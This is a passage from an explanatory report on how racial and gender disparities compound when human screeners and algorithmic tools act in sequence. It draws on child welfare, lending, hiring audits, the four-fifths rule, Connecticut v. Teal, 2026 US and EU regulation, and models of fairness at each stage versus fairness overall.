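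These shares imply that referrals involving Black children are about six times as common, relative to population, as other referrals. The figure is rough because the county's children may have a different racial mix from its residents overall, and because the study counts a referral as Black if any child on it is Black. The county's call screeners add much less to the disparity. From 2010 to 2019, they sent about 49% of neglect referrals involving Black children for investigation, compared with 40% of the others. The gap narrowed by about 3 percentage points once screeners could see the tool's score.

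Researchers disagree about why reporting differs by race. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to miss it if the child was white. More recent work suggests that differences in actual risk, linked to poverty, are probably the main cause. When researchers control for income, the racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrink and sometimes reverse. But a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Because that study includes only children who had already been reported, it measures discrimination after a report, not in the decision to report.

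Allegheny's records of abuse referrals come closer to testing whether people report Black families on weaker grounds. State law requires the county to investigate every referral that alleges abuse, so call screeners don't filter these cases. Before the county introduced the tool in 2016, investigators confirmed an allegation in 24% of abuse referrals involving Black children and 21% of those involving white children. Afterwards, the figures were 13% and 12%. If people had reported Black families on much weaker grounds and nothing else had differed, the share for Black children should have been lower than the share for white children.

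This doesn't rule out bias in reporting. Investigators may confirm allegations against Black families more readily, or maltreatment may be more common among Black families because they are more often poor. In the second case, the two shares could be similar even if people reported Black families on weaker evidence. As with a recruiter's screened pool, the cases that get through fit several explanations.

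The tool predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. Its inputs include past referrals and records from courts and jails, but not race. A group that people report more often therefore tends to have more history for the tool to count, whether or not the reports were justified. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), an account of a critical audit, argues that some of the inputs permanently mark families as risky and give them no recourse.

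Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* that the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the call screeners did. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison theoretical because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The comparison is still evidence that the scores differ considerably by race among reported families.

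Before Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a child's removal within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals by about half, but this result was only marginally significant when they used abuse referrals, which the tool doesn't affect, as a control group. An earlier evaluation that the county commissioned, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), found suggestive evidence that the gap in removals had disappeared.

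The county can also follow children whose referrals it chose not to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, 3.0% of neglect referrals involving Black children were not investigated but were followed by a foster care placement within six months, compared with 1.5% for white children. Afterwards, the figures were 2.7% and 1.2%. These missed cases suggest that many of the reports about Black children were not trivial, although the authorities also decide on foster care placements, and those decisions could reflect bias.

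### Applicants whom a lender turned away

Lenders have studied the missing outcomes longest. They use the term *reject inference* for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 60 of those borrowers default. The default rate for all 1,000 applicants would be 10% if the other 400 would also have defaulted at 10%, but 18% if they would have defaulted at 30%.

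There are several ways to fill the gap:

- *Augmentation* gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. It is close to the weighting that Li and colleagues used for hiring, and it fails in the same way if the loan officer relied on information that isn't in the records.
- The *Heckman method* models acceptance and repayment together, which allows unrecorded factors to influence both. The price is stronger assumptions about how those factors are distributed.
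- *Self-learning* uses a model trained on accepted borrowers to predict outcomes for some of the rejected applicants, adds those predictions to the data and trains the model again. Early mistakes can reinforce themselves.
- A lender can buy data on how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that such data may be unaffordable or unavailable.

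Most lenders can't check the results. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) checked them with data from a randomised trial that represented all potential borrowers. A new version of self-learning predicted repayment better and earned more profit than the alternatives, but the potential gain from reject inference was modest. Correcting how lenders evaluate their models was much more promising, because a model that looks best among accepted borrowers may not be the best for everyone who applies.

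These results concern accuracy and profit, so they don't show whether reject inference narrows or widens gaps between groups. The formula from Valdrighi and colleagues shows how it could distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a bank rejects 20% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, and reject inference overestimates repayment among the rejected by 10 percentage points in both groups. The estimated repayment rate across all applicants is then 2 points too high for A and 5 points too high for B, so the comparison is off by 3 points in B's favour.

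Reject inference can also target the wrong people in a human-first process. If a loan officer still decides who applies, a model needs to predict repayment for the applicants the officer sends forward, including those an earlier model rejected, but not for people the officer turns away. If the officer discourages someone from applying, the bank has no application from which to infer anything.

### What the missing records would add

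Records in the three settings are missing different information. A bank usually has the applications it rejected but doesn't know whether those applicants would have repaid. A child welfare agency can see what later happened to many of the children it didn't investigate, but knows nothing about children nobody reported. Police often don't know how many people they saw and ignored.

An analyst who has no data on the people filtered out can still calculate the tool's stage ratio, check its predictions against recorded outcomes and, if the files are good enough, test whether a later decision maker treated similar cases alike. To calculate the cumulative ratio, the analyst also needs to know how many people in each group faced the first decision. Knox and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, counts of the Black and white people whom police encounter in comparable circumstances would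 be enough to estimate the total effect of race on the use of force. They suggest collecting these counts with traffic cameras. In the example with 1,000 people from each group, police used force on 4.5% of the Black people and 3% of the white people.

Counts are enough for this purpose because police can't use force on someone they never stop, just as a company can't hire an applicant its recruiter has rejected. But counts don't show how many rejected applicants were qualified or how many rejected borrowers would have repaid. Finding that out requires outcome data for at least some of those people, as in Kozodoi's trial.

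The same numbers mean something different when selection is harmful. Suppose one stage selects 200 people from group B and 100 from an equally large group A, and a tool then gives high scores to 60 of those from B and 40 of those from A. The tool's stage ratio of B to A is 0.75, and the cumulative ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5. In hiring, the tool has reduced B's advantage, whereas in criminal justice, where the first stage is arrest, it has reduced B's disadvantage but still left B with 1.5 times as many people labelled high-risk as A.

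In hiring, underrating a group tends to last longer than overrating it, but with a pretrial risk score, overrating risk is harder to correct. A defendant whom a judge jails because of a high score has no chance to show that release would have been safe.

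## Audits and legal tests of the algorithm's stage

An audit of a hiring tool usually compares groups' pass rates among only the people the tool scored. When a recruiter screens applicants first, the ratio of those rates describes only the tool's stage and leaves out everyone the recruiter turned away.

The denominator also affects whether a gap looks like chance. Auditors in the US often use this test:

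*z* = (*s*_A − *s*_B) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B))

Here *s* is a group's pass rate, *n* is the number of its members in that rate's denominator, and *p* is the pass rate of both groups together. A value of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. In the first worked example, the recruiter passed 300 of A's 1,000 applicants and 200 of B's, and the tool then selected 60 of A's 300 and 30 of B's 200.

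| What the auditor tests | Pass rates, A and B | Ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| The tool | 20% and 15% | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| The whole process | 6% and 3% | 0.50 | 3.2 |

An auditor who compared the 90 selections only with the applicants the tool scored would find a gap that could easily be due to chance. Comparing them with everyone who applied gives clear evidence of a disparity.

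### Seven stages in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* audits Barcelona Activa, following job seekers through seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms and enters them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns the matching profiles. The analyst reviews these and draws up a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

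Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply a cumulative ratio of about 0.93 between women's and men's hiring rates. The agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions, so the hiring figure may be incomplete.

The shortlisting rates were less even.

| Groups compared | Shortlisting rates | Ratio |
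|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Women and men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women and men, over €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Other EU and Spanish origin | 5.80% and 10.27% | 0.565 |
| Non-EU and Spanish origin | 6.48% and 10.27% | 0.631 |
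| Non-binary people and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.295 |

The gaps between women and men come from large samples, but the salary figures seem to leave out many entries, because men's rate is below 10% in all three salary bands but 11.89% overall. The figure for non-binary people comes from only 285 entries, about 10 of which led to a shortlist. The figures by origin don't account for language skills or foreign qualifications. One of them can't be right as it stands, because the audit puts the non-EU group at 242 but reports that 0.077% of it reached employers, which would be less than one person.

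Comparing the platform's matches with the shortlists comes closest to isolating one human decision. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted, so analysts picked women at about 0.46 times the rate of men. In healthcare, women's share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, which means women were picked at about 1.28 times the rate of men. In most sectors, women's share did not change significantly.

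A ratio can't show that a group is missing from the data altogether. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but don't appear at any stage. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

The disparities also changed over time, which an audit of a single year would have missed. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's rate seems to have improved relative to men's too.

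### Why the audit can't blame the analyst or the software

Suppose a qualified woman doesn't appear in the search results for a vacancy. The analyst may have chosen a search term that her profile lacks, or filtered by sex or age, which the platform allows. The platform may have failed to match two words for the same occupation. Or she may never have been in the pool the analyst searched. None of these four causes leaves a trace in the agency's data.

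The agency doesn't record the search terms, the filters or the profiles that a search leaves out, and TalentClue keeps its matching and ranking rules secret. Even comparing matches with shortlists can't prove that analysts were biased, because the data don't include qualifications or work experience. To separate the analyst's influence from the platform's, an auditor would need at least a log of each search and the full list of profiles it ran on.

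*Applied and Filtered* argues that an audit of the model's output alone would have cleared this system. However, the near-equal result covers the whole process, from registration to hiring, and shows that an overall average can hide gaps within it. Auditing the platform's stage itself would have been impossible because no one knows whom the platform left out.

### What happens when auditors pool jobs

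Combining different jobs can hide disparities in the same way. In data on 4 million applications that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics, the Black-to-white ratio was 0.90 when they pooled all positions. When they tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough Black applicants to analyse had a ratio below 0.80 that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The data don't measure any human filter before the games.

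Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, using the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people apply for each kind of job. The model passes 50% of white applicants for both kinds, but 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 35% for finance jobs. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.70 for finance jobs, but 0.95 when both kinds of job are pooled.

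Pooling can also hide the effects of different recruiters. Suppose one vendor serves two employers, one with the stricter recruiter from the earlier example and one with the less accurate recruiter. The tool's stage ratio is 1.17 at the first and just under 0.80 at the second. If the vendor combines the two screened pools, the tool passes 64.8% of group A and 61.6% of group B, a ratio of 0.95, although the cumulative ratio is 0.70 at both employers.

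### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 threshold comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted jointly. The agencies generally treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for enforcement, not a definition of discrimination. A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying, while a larger gap may not be if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual.

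The four-fifths rule works poorly for stages that most people pass. If a recruiter passes 97% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is 0.93, although members of B are more than three times as likely to be rejected. Small gaps can also compound across stages. Three stages with a ratio of 0.85 each would all pass the rule, but their cumulative ratio is 0.61. And since the rule uses overall pass rates, it doesn't distinguish between a group that faces a harsher standard and one with a smaller share of qualified applicants.

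Under the Guidelines, if a process with several stages has an adverse impact overall, the employer should examine each part. If it doesn't, the agencies will usually not act against a single part, an approach often called the *bottom line*.

### A fair total after an unequal test

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court decided whether an employer is protected from a discrimination lawsuit if its final selections show no disparity against a protected group. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test. It then chose among those who passed based on past work, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and applied what a lower court described as an affirmative action programme.

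| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the test | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Got a promotion | 11 (42% of those who passed) | 35 (17%) | 2.5 |
| Promotions as a share of all who took the test | 23% | 14% | 1.7 |

Black employees who had failed the test sued. By five votes to four, the Court held that the favourable overall result neither prevented them from bringing a claim nor gave the state a defence. It reasoned that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, protects individuals, and that promoting other Black employees did not help those the test had excluded. The state could still try to show that the test was related to the job. The dissenters replied that disparate impact, the theory under which an employer can be liable for unequal effects it did not intend,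 compares groups, so a group that does well overall has suffered no such impact.

In *Teal*, the test came first and people decided afterwards. The same reasoning applies when people screen first. If a recruiter rejects group B too often and the employer then adjusts its tool to restore the balance, the adjustment does not help the people the recruiter rejected. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court ruled that disparate-impact claims can cover subjective human decisions as well as tests.

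Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must normally identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. But if the plaintiff can show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the process as a single practice. That might happen to an employer that kept as few records as Barcelona Activa.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

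The federal government has largely stopped enforcing these rules. A 2025 executive order rejected much of disparate-impact liability, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigations based on it (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*).

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's lawyers for the executive branch went further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so press employers to make decisions by race. Under its reading, disparate impact is only a means of uncovering likely intentional discrimination. It sets three conditions:

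- An employer can defend a practice by showing that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose.
- The plaintiff must show that the practice itself, and not some other practice of the employer, caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff must identify an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact.

The second condition could be hard to meet when humans screen first. In the example of the less accurate recruiter, the employer could blame the recruiter for the tool's low ratio, while the recruiter's own ratio of 0.88 would pass the four-fifths rule. A plaintiff might then find no single practice that is easy to challenge, even though the cumulative ratio is 0.70.

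The opinion guides the executive branch but can't overturn Teal or the 1991 statute. CBS News reported that some former lawyers from the department's Civil Rights Division strongly disagreed with it. According to the National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination claims, which come under a different law.

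Federal agencies have since begun to dismantle the Guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final EEOC rule in November 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts, effective January 2027. By 20 October, the EEOC had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

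The duty to keep records has so far lasted longer. In June 2026, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval for record-keeping under the Guidelines until June 2029, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). These records matter for human-first screening because they can show who applied before anyone was rejected. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the separate reports in which employers state the make-up of their workforce. Those reports never included the number of applicants a recruiter had turned away, so they couldn't have been used to work out the total number of applicants.

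### Who counts as an applicant

The federal agencies defined "applicant" broadly in 1979. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* describes an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in being considered for a job, though the details depend on how the employer recruits. By that definition, all 2,000 people in the first worked example are applicants, including the 1,500 the tool never scored.

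A 2005 Labor Department rule for federal contractors defined applicants more narrowly. It counted people who applied online only if, among other conditions, the contractor had considered them and their applications showed the basic qualifications. A recruiter who rejected people for lacking a required licence could therefore also exclude them from the denominator of the selection rate. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order underlying the rule.

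Courts have begun to consider a related question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over a widely used hiring platform. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. In 2025, the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed on a preliminary basis for a large group of applicants aged 40 and over. The case was still ongoing after the pymetrics study came out in May 2026, according to HR Dive. Neither ruling settled whether someone whom a recruiter rejects before a tool runs counts as an applicant to that tool.

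### New York's audits of the tool

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion, and employers must publish a summary of the results. If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. If it gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't require a minimum ratio.

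The calculation with scores can include only people the tool has scored. It is less clear whom the calculation with selections includes, because the city's rules allow an auditor to divide by the number who applied for the position, but the audit uses data from the tool's own operation, which may not include people the recruiter rejected. In the version of the worked example with 54 and 36 invitations, the ratio is 1.00 if the auditor counts only the people scored and 0.67 if the count includes everyone who applied.

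Using the median can also make a disparity look smaller, because the same gap in average scores lowers the ratio more when fewer people pass. With the earlier gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the ratio is 0.84 if half of the reference group passes but 0.69 if only 10% does. An employer with few places would have a ratio near 0.69 in its own hiring, though the published audit might report one near 0.84.

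Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers and doesn't address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. Compliance also seems patchy. *Applied and Filtered* cites a study by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. If employers with poor results are less likely to post, the published ratios could be better than is typical.

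### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk. Providers, the organisations that develop them, will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and monitor the systems throughout their use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to *Applied and Filtered*, EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

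The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and its monitoring duty doesn't specify which pool to measure. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring fairness among the candidates who enter, in the system's output and in the final hiring decisions. In a human-first process, the first measurement would have to take place before the recruiter screens anyone. Otherwise it would miss the candidates the recruiter rejected, as an audit of the tool does.

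The Act also requires employers that control a system's input data to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Someone could argue that this duty covers a recruiter's choice of whom to send to the tool. The duty has not yet taken effect, so courts have not tested that argument.

Privacy law makes these measurements difficult. He and colleagues read the Act as allowing the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find bias during a system's development but not to monitor the system afterwards. An employer usually can't rely on candidates' consent either, because people who want a job may not feel free to refuse.

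In their solution, an independent third party asks candidates for the information. It splits each answer into two random-looking numbers, gives one to the hiring company and keeps the other. Neither number reveals anything alone, but the two parties can jointly calculate totals for each group. A European job platform ran the system on about 1.8 million applications in 46 minutes. The method could also cover people whom a recruiter rejects, if the third party asks everyone who applies. But answering is voluntary, so the totals may mislead if some groups answer less often.

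He and colleagues also recommend reporting two averages across jobs, one that weights every job equally and one that gives more weight to jobs with more candidates. This helps if results from a few large jobs hide problems in many small ones. It wouldn't help in the warehouse and finance example, because the jobs have equal numbers of applicants. The gaps of 10 points in one direction and 15 in the other come to 2.5 points under both averages, so the auditor still has to look at each job.

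### Testing each stage or the whole process

The best argument for testing each stage, and the one that decided Teal, is that a person rejected by an unjustified barrier is no better off because other members of the same group do well later. Checking only the overall result would have missed the 22 Black candidates who failed Connecticut's written test. Testing each stage also helps an employer identify which practice to examine, although the tool's ratio alone can mislead about the cause, as the two recruiters show.

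Whole-process tests have the advantage of using a cumulative ratio, which includes rejections at every stage. A test of one stage considers only the people who reach it, so an employer's tool can have a perfect ratio even when the employer selects far fewer people from one group because a recruiter has already rejected them. The cumulative ratio also captures the combined effect of small gaps that would each pass a stage test.

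The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal totals pushes employers towards quotas. This is a serious objection to treating a low cumulative ratio as proof of discrimination, but a weaker objection to calculating the ratio, because an employer can investigate why it is low without selecting anyone by race or sex.

Neither argument supports auditing the tool alone. If every barrier matters to the people it excludes, the recruiter's screen needs testing as much as the algorithm does, and if the overall result matters, the count has to begin with everyone who applied. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and track how they do. In a human-first process, those applicants would skip the recruiter's screen and go straight to the tool, which would show how it scores each group in an unfiltered pool.

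## What changing one stage does to the final outcome

An employer that wants to reduce a disparity can change how the recruiter screens, how the tool scores or who applies. Because the ratios at each stage multiply, the choice of stage seems unimportant. Bower and colleagues simulated their example of 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, 20 interviews and 2 jobs, and found that results also varied around the average by the same amount whichever stage favoured the minority. An employer could get the same outcome by recruiting more minority applicants. Bower and colleagues suggest that the public may accept a preference in interviews more readily than one in hiring.

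A later stage can also cancel the effect of an earlier one. If the employer interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, 5 of the 20 interviewees come from the minority. If it then hires minority interviewees at a third of the majority's rate, the expected hires are 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, the same as with no preference at either stage.

### When the recruiter and the tool agree

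The rates still multiply even if the recruiter and the tool make correlated errors, because the second rate covers only people who passed the first stage. But in that case, the employer may not be able to change one rate without changing the other.

Suppose the recruiter passes 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and 60% in group B. If the tool scored every qualified applicant, it would pass the better half of each group. The recruiter then raises group B's pass rate to 80%. The table assumes normally distributed scores.

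| Correlation between recruiter and tool among qualified people | B's qualified applicants selected before the change | After the change | Ratio of B's rate to A's before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 46% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The recruiter's pass rate for B rises by a third in every row, but the number of qualified people selected from B rises by a third, a fifth or not at all. It doesn't rise with perfect agreement, because the tool rejects all the extra people. The effect of a change at the tool's stage is more predictable. If the employer raises the tool's pass rate for B's qualified survivors by a third, the number selected also rises by a third, provided there are enough survivors.

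### Fairness at every stage or only at the end

An employer could require equal pass rates across groups at every stage, or allow unequal rates early on as long as the final rates are equal. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) calls the first *local fairness* and the second *global fairness*. Local fairness implies global fairness, but not the reverse.

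Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, apply for 40 jobs, and the employer can interview 120 people. Half of A's interviewees are qualified but only a quarter of B's, perhaps because B's CVs are harder to read. If the employer interviews 60 people from each group, it finds 30 qualified people in A and 15 in B, so hiring 20 from each group means hiring 5 unqualified people from B. If it interviews 40 from A and 80 from B, it finds 20 qualified people in each group and hires only them. Both plans are globally fair because they hire equally from each group, but only the first is locally fair, because it also interviews equally from each group.

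The *price of local fairness* is the share of qualified people among those selected under the best globally fair plan, divided by the same share under the best locally fair plan. In this example it is 100% divided by 87.5%, or 1.14. The researchers calculated it for two-stage selections from three public datasets on income, reoffending and credit, with 30% of people selected in the end. The ratio reached 1.6 in some cases. Under the best globally fair plans, first-stage pass rates differed between groups by up to 60 percentage points.

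The globally fair plan had a larger advantage if the decision maker learned group membership only at the second stage, because the plan could then compensate for earlier inequality. If the decision maker knew group membership from the start, the advantage was generally smaller, and the plan was more unequal at the first stage.

These results assume that one planner sets both stages and knows exactly how every recorded fact relates to being qualified, but a recruiter and a tool vendor rarely plan together. The study also doesn't cover processes where later stages have less information than earlier ones, as when a recruiter can guess an applicant's group, which is often possible, but the tool has no access to it.

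### Adjusting a process that already exists

Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, take the tests as given and change only who moves on after each one. In their example, a test passes all of A's qualified applicants but only 80% of B's, and half of the unqualified applicants in both groups. An employer can give qualified people equal chances in two ways:

- It can advance everyone from B who passes but only a random 80% of those from A who pass.
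- It can advance everyone from A who passes and everyone from B, whether they pass or not.

With 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants in each group, the random cut sends 250 people to the final interview, of whom 160 (64%) are qualified. Ignoring B's test results sends 350 people, of whom 200 (57%) are qualified. The random cut makes interviews more productive but turns away 20 qualified members of A who would otherwise have advanced.

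Blum and colleagues prove that an employer who cares only about the share of interviewees who are qualified can meet equal opportunity at every stage without lowering that share. This is compatible with the price of 1.6 because they assume the employer has plenty of applicants and no fixed number of places at each stage. They also assume a person's chance of passing a test depends only on their group and whether they are qualified, so once those are known, earlier results don't help predict later ones. If the employer also wants to avoid losing qualified applicants, the best plan may no longer be fair at every stage.

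Both policies treat people differently by group, which discrimination law may forbid. A policy that ignores group membership can be much worse, and in some cases the only fair policy of this kind is to skip all the tests. An employer also needs to know how many qualified people in each group the recruiter rejects to design either policy, and a human-first process usually doesn't record this.

### Equal pass rates at the first stage

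In Emelianov and colleagues' 2020 model, equal pass rates across groups at a noisy first stage can improve the quality of the people finally selected. In their main illustration, with places for 10% of applicants, quality improved when the shortlist included less than about 20% of applicants or more than half. The gain reached 40% in some simulations, while the loss for shortlists between those sizes was never more than 2%.

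Another test of the model used the entrance exam scores of 384,977 applicants to India's elite engineering colleges, with artificial noise added that was larger for women. Equal pass rates for men and women raised the average score of those finally selected by up to 20%. The gain shrank as the shortlist grew, because a long shortlist contained enough strong candidates even without equal pass rates.

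Requiring equal pass rates at the first stage can make the final result less equal. When places are scarce, a recruiter who doesn't realise how unreliable their impressions are passes more people from the group they judge less reliably. But more of that group get through by luck and fail at the second stage. The extra passes partly make up for these failures, and an equal-rate rule removes them. A recruiter who discounts unreliable impressions already passes fewer people from that group, so the same rule would send more of that group to the tool.

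### Interview quotas

Since 2003, the Rooney Rule has required American football teams in the NFL to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In 2023, 56% of companies in the S&P 500 reported a similar policy for senior jobs. Between 2015 and 2022, a third of the NFL interviews went to Black candidates, who got 8 of the 56 jobs. Per interview, they were about a third as likely as other candidates to be hired.

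Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues show in *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* that a quota can achieve less than hoped even when nobody is biased. In their model, groups A and B are equally able, but CVs reveal less about candidates from B. Interviews reveal each candidate's true value to the firm, so a firm that interviewed everyone would hire equally from both groups.

In an invented example of what happens with fewer interviews, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and the correlation between CV score and true value is 0.89 for A and 0.71 for B. The firm interviews the same share of each group and, for simplicity, hires every interviewee whose true value is in the top 10% of all applicants.

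| Share of each group interviewed | Hires from A | Hires from B | Cumulative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 47 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 91 | 70 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 99 | 90 | 0.91 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

If the firm interviews equal numbers from A and B, it hires fewer people from B, because more of B's best people have unremarkable CVs and never get an interview. The firm would have to interview about 400 people from B to hire about as many as it does by interviewing 200 from A. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues find that a firm may choose to interview more people from B and still hire fewer of them.

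The model fits a human-first process well if the recruiter finds one group's CVs harder to judge and the tool is very accurate. It probably doesn't fully explain the NFL case, where the gap was much larger than in this example and race was the strongest statistical predictor of who got hired.

Competition between employers can weaken a quota further. Suppose only the most attractive firm adopts one. It interviews more borderline candidates from B and fewer from A. A less attractive firm can then get borderline candidates from A more easily, so it may interview them instead of those from B. In some examples, the two firms together hire fewer people from B than before. Strong candidates from both groups benefit because the quota replaces some of their competitors at the top firm with weaker ones.

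*Soft Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (2020) describes another way such a policy can backfire. The firm evaluates candidates in steps and can stop partway to evaluate someone else. Early results are less reliable for minority candidates, so more of those who start badly are qualified, and they lose more when the firm moves on. If this effect is strong enough, adding minority candidates to the pool can lower the chance that the firm hires one.

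*Fair Funnels* (2026), by Eunjee Kim, Xiaoyang Long and Jordan Tong, also studies interventions in multistage hiring. According to Farajollahzadeh and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Kim and others, apparently an earlier version, finds that interventions at the first stage are more effective than those at the second when a minority faces both biased and less accurate evaluation. That paper's model has a fixed cost for each interview and hire but no limit on either, so interviewing more minority candidates doesn't take places from others or change the standard for being hired. It does both in Farajollahzadeh and colleagues' model, where places are limited. An employer that can afford to interview more people thus has a stronger case for acting early than one that can only redistribute its interviews.

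### Balanced shortlists and the order of stages

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated how well gender-balanced shortlists would work at eight US technology companies, using records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs. They trained one model to predict recruiters' screening decisions and another for hiring managers' decisions. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43. They then simulated an algorithm that screens as the recruiters did but shortlists equal numbers of men and women.

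In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the manager's first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, the shares were 23%, 50% and 36%. The simulation assumed that managers were unbiased, so women's share fell after the shortlist only because the algorithm had used a lower cutoff for women and the managers partly agreed with the algorithm's scores about which candidates were weaker.

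The overall shares imply a women-to-men ratio of about 0.69 at the managers' stage, although the cumulative ratio is about 1.5. Someone who looked only at that stage might accuse the managers of bias. In a human-first process, an auditor who looked only at the tool could make the same mistake if a recruiter had already balanced the pool.

Correlation between the two stages has the same effect when the human screens first. When a recruiter passes equal numbers of men and women from a pool with fewer women, and the tool then applies one cutoff, women's share falls further if the tool's scores closely match the recruiter's judgement. A tool trained to imitate recruiters would therefore lose much of the benefit of a balanced pool. Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that a less similar second assessment can also improve the quality of hires if it is equally accurate, because it adds new information.

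Their proposed remedy is harder to transfer to human-first screening. They designed an algorithm that shortlists women and men whom managers are likely to rate equally highly. In simulations, it produced the most diverse hires of the seven methods they compared, with little loss of quality. It works because the algorithm goes first and can choose people the manager will like. For a recruiter who goes first to do the same, the employer would have to show the recruiter the tool's likely scores, and the process would no longer really be human-first.

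### Whether a first screener can make a later evaluator treat groups alike

*Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (2019), by Kannan, Roth and Ziani, studies a college that admits students based on an entrance exam and an employer that then hires graduates. The employer is rational and knows each graduate's group. The college wants equally able people from both groups to have the same chance of being hired, and wants the employer to have no reason to consider group membership. According to Emelianov and colleagues, the college can achieve both goals if it doesn't report grades, but in some settings it can achieve neither if it does.

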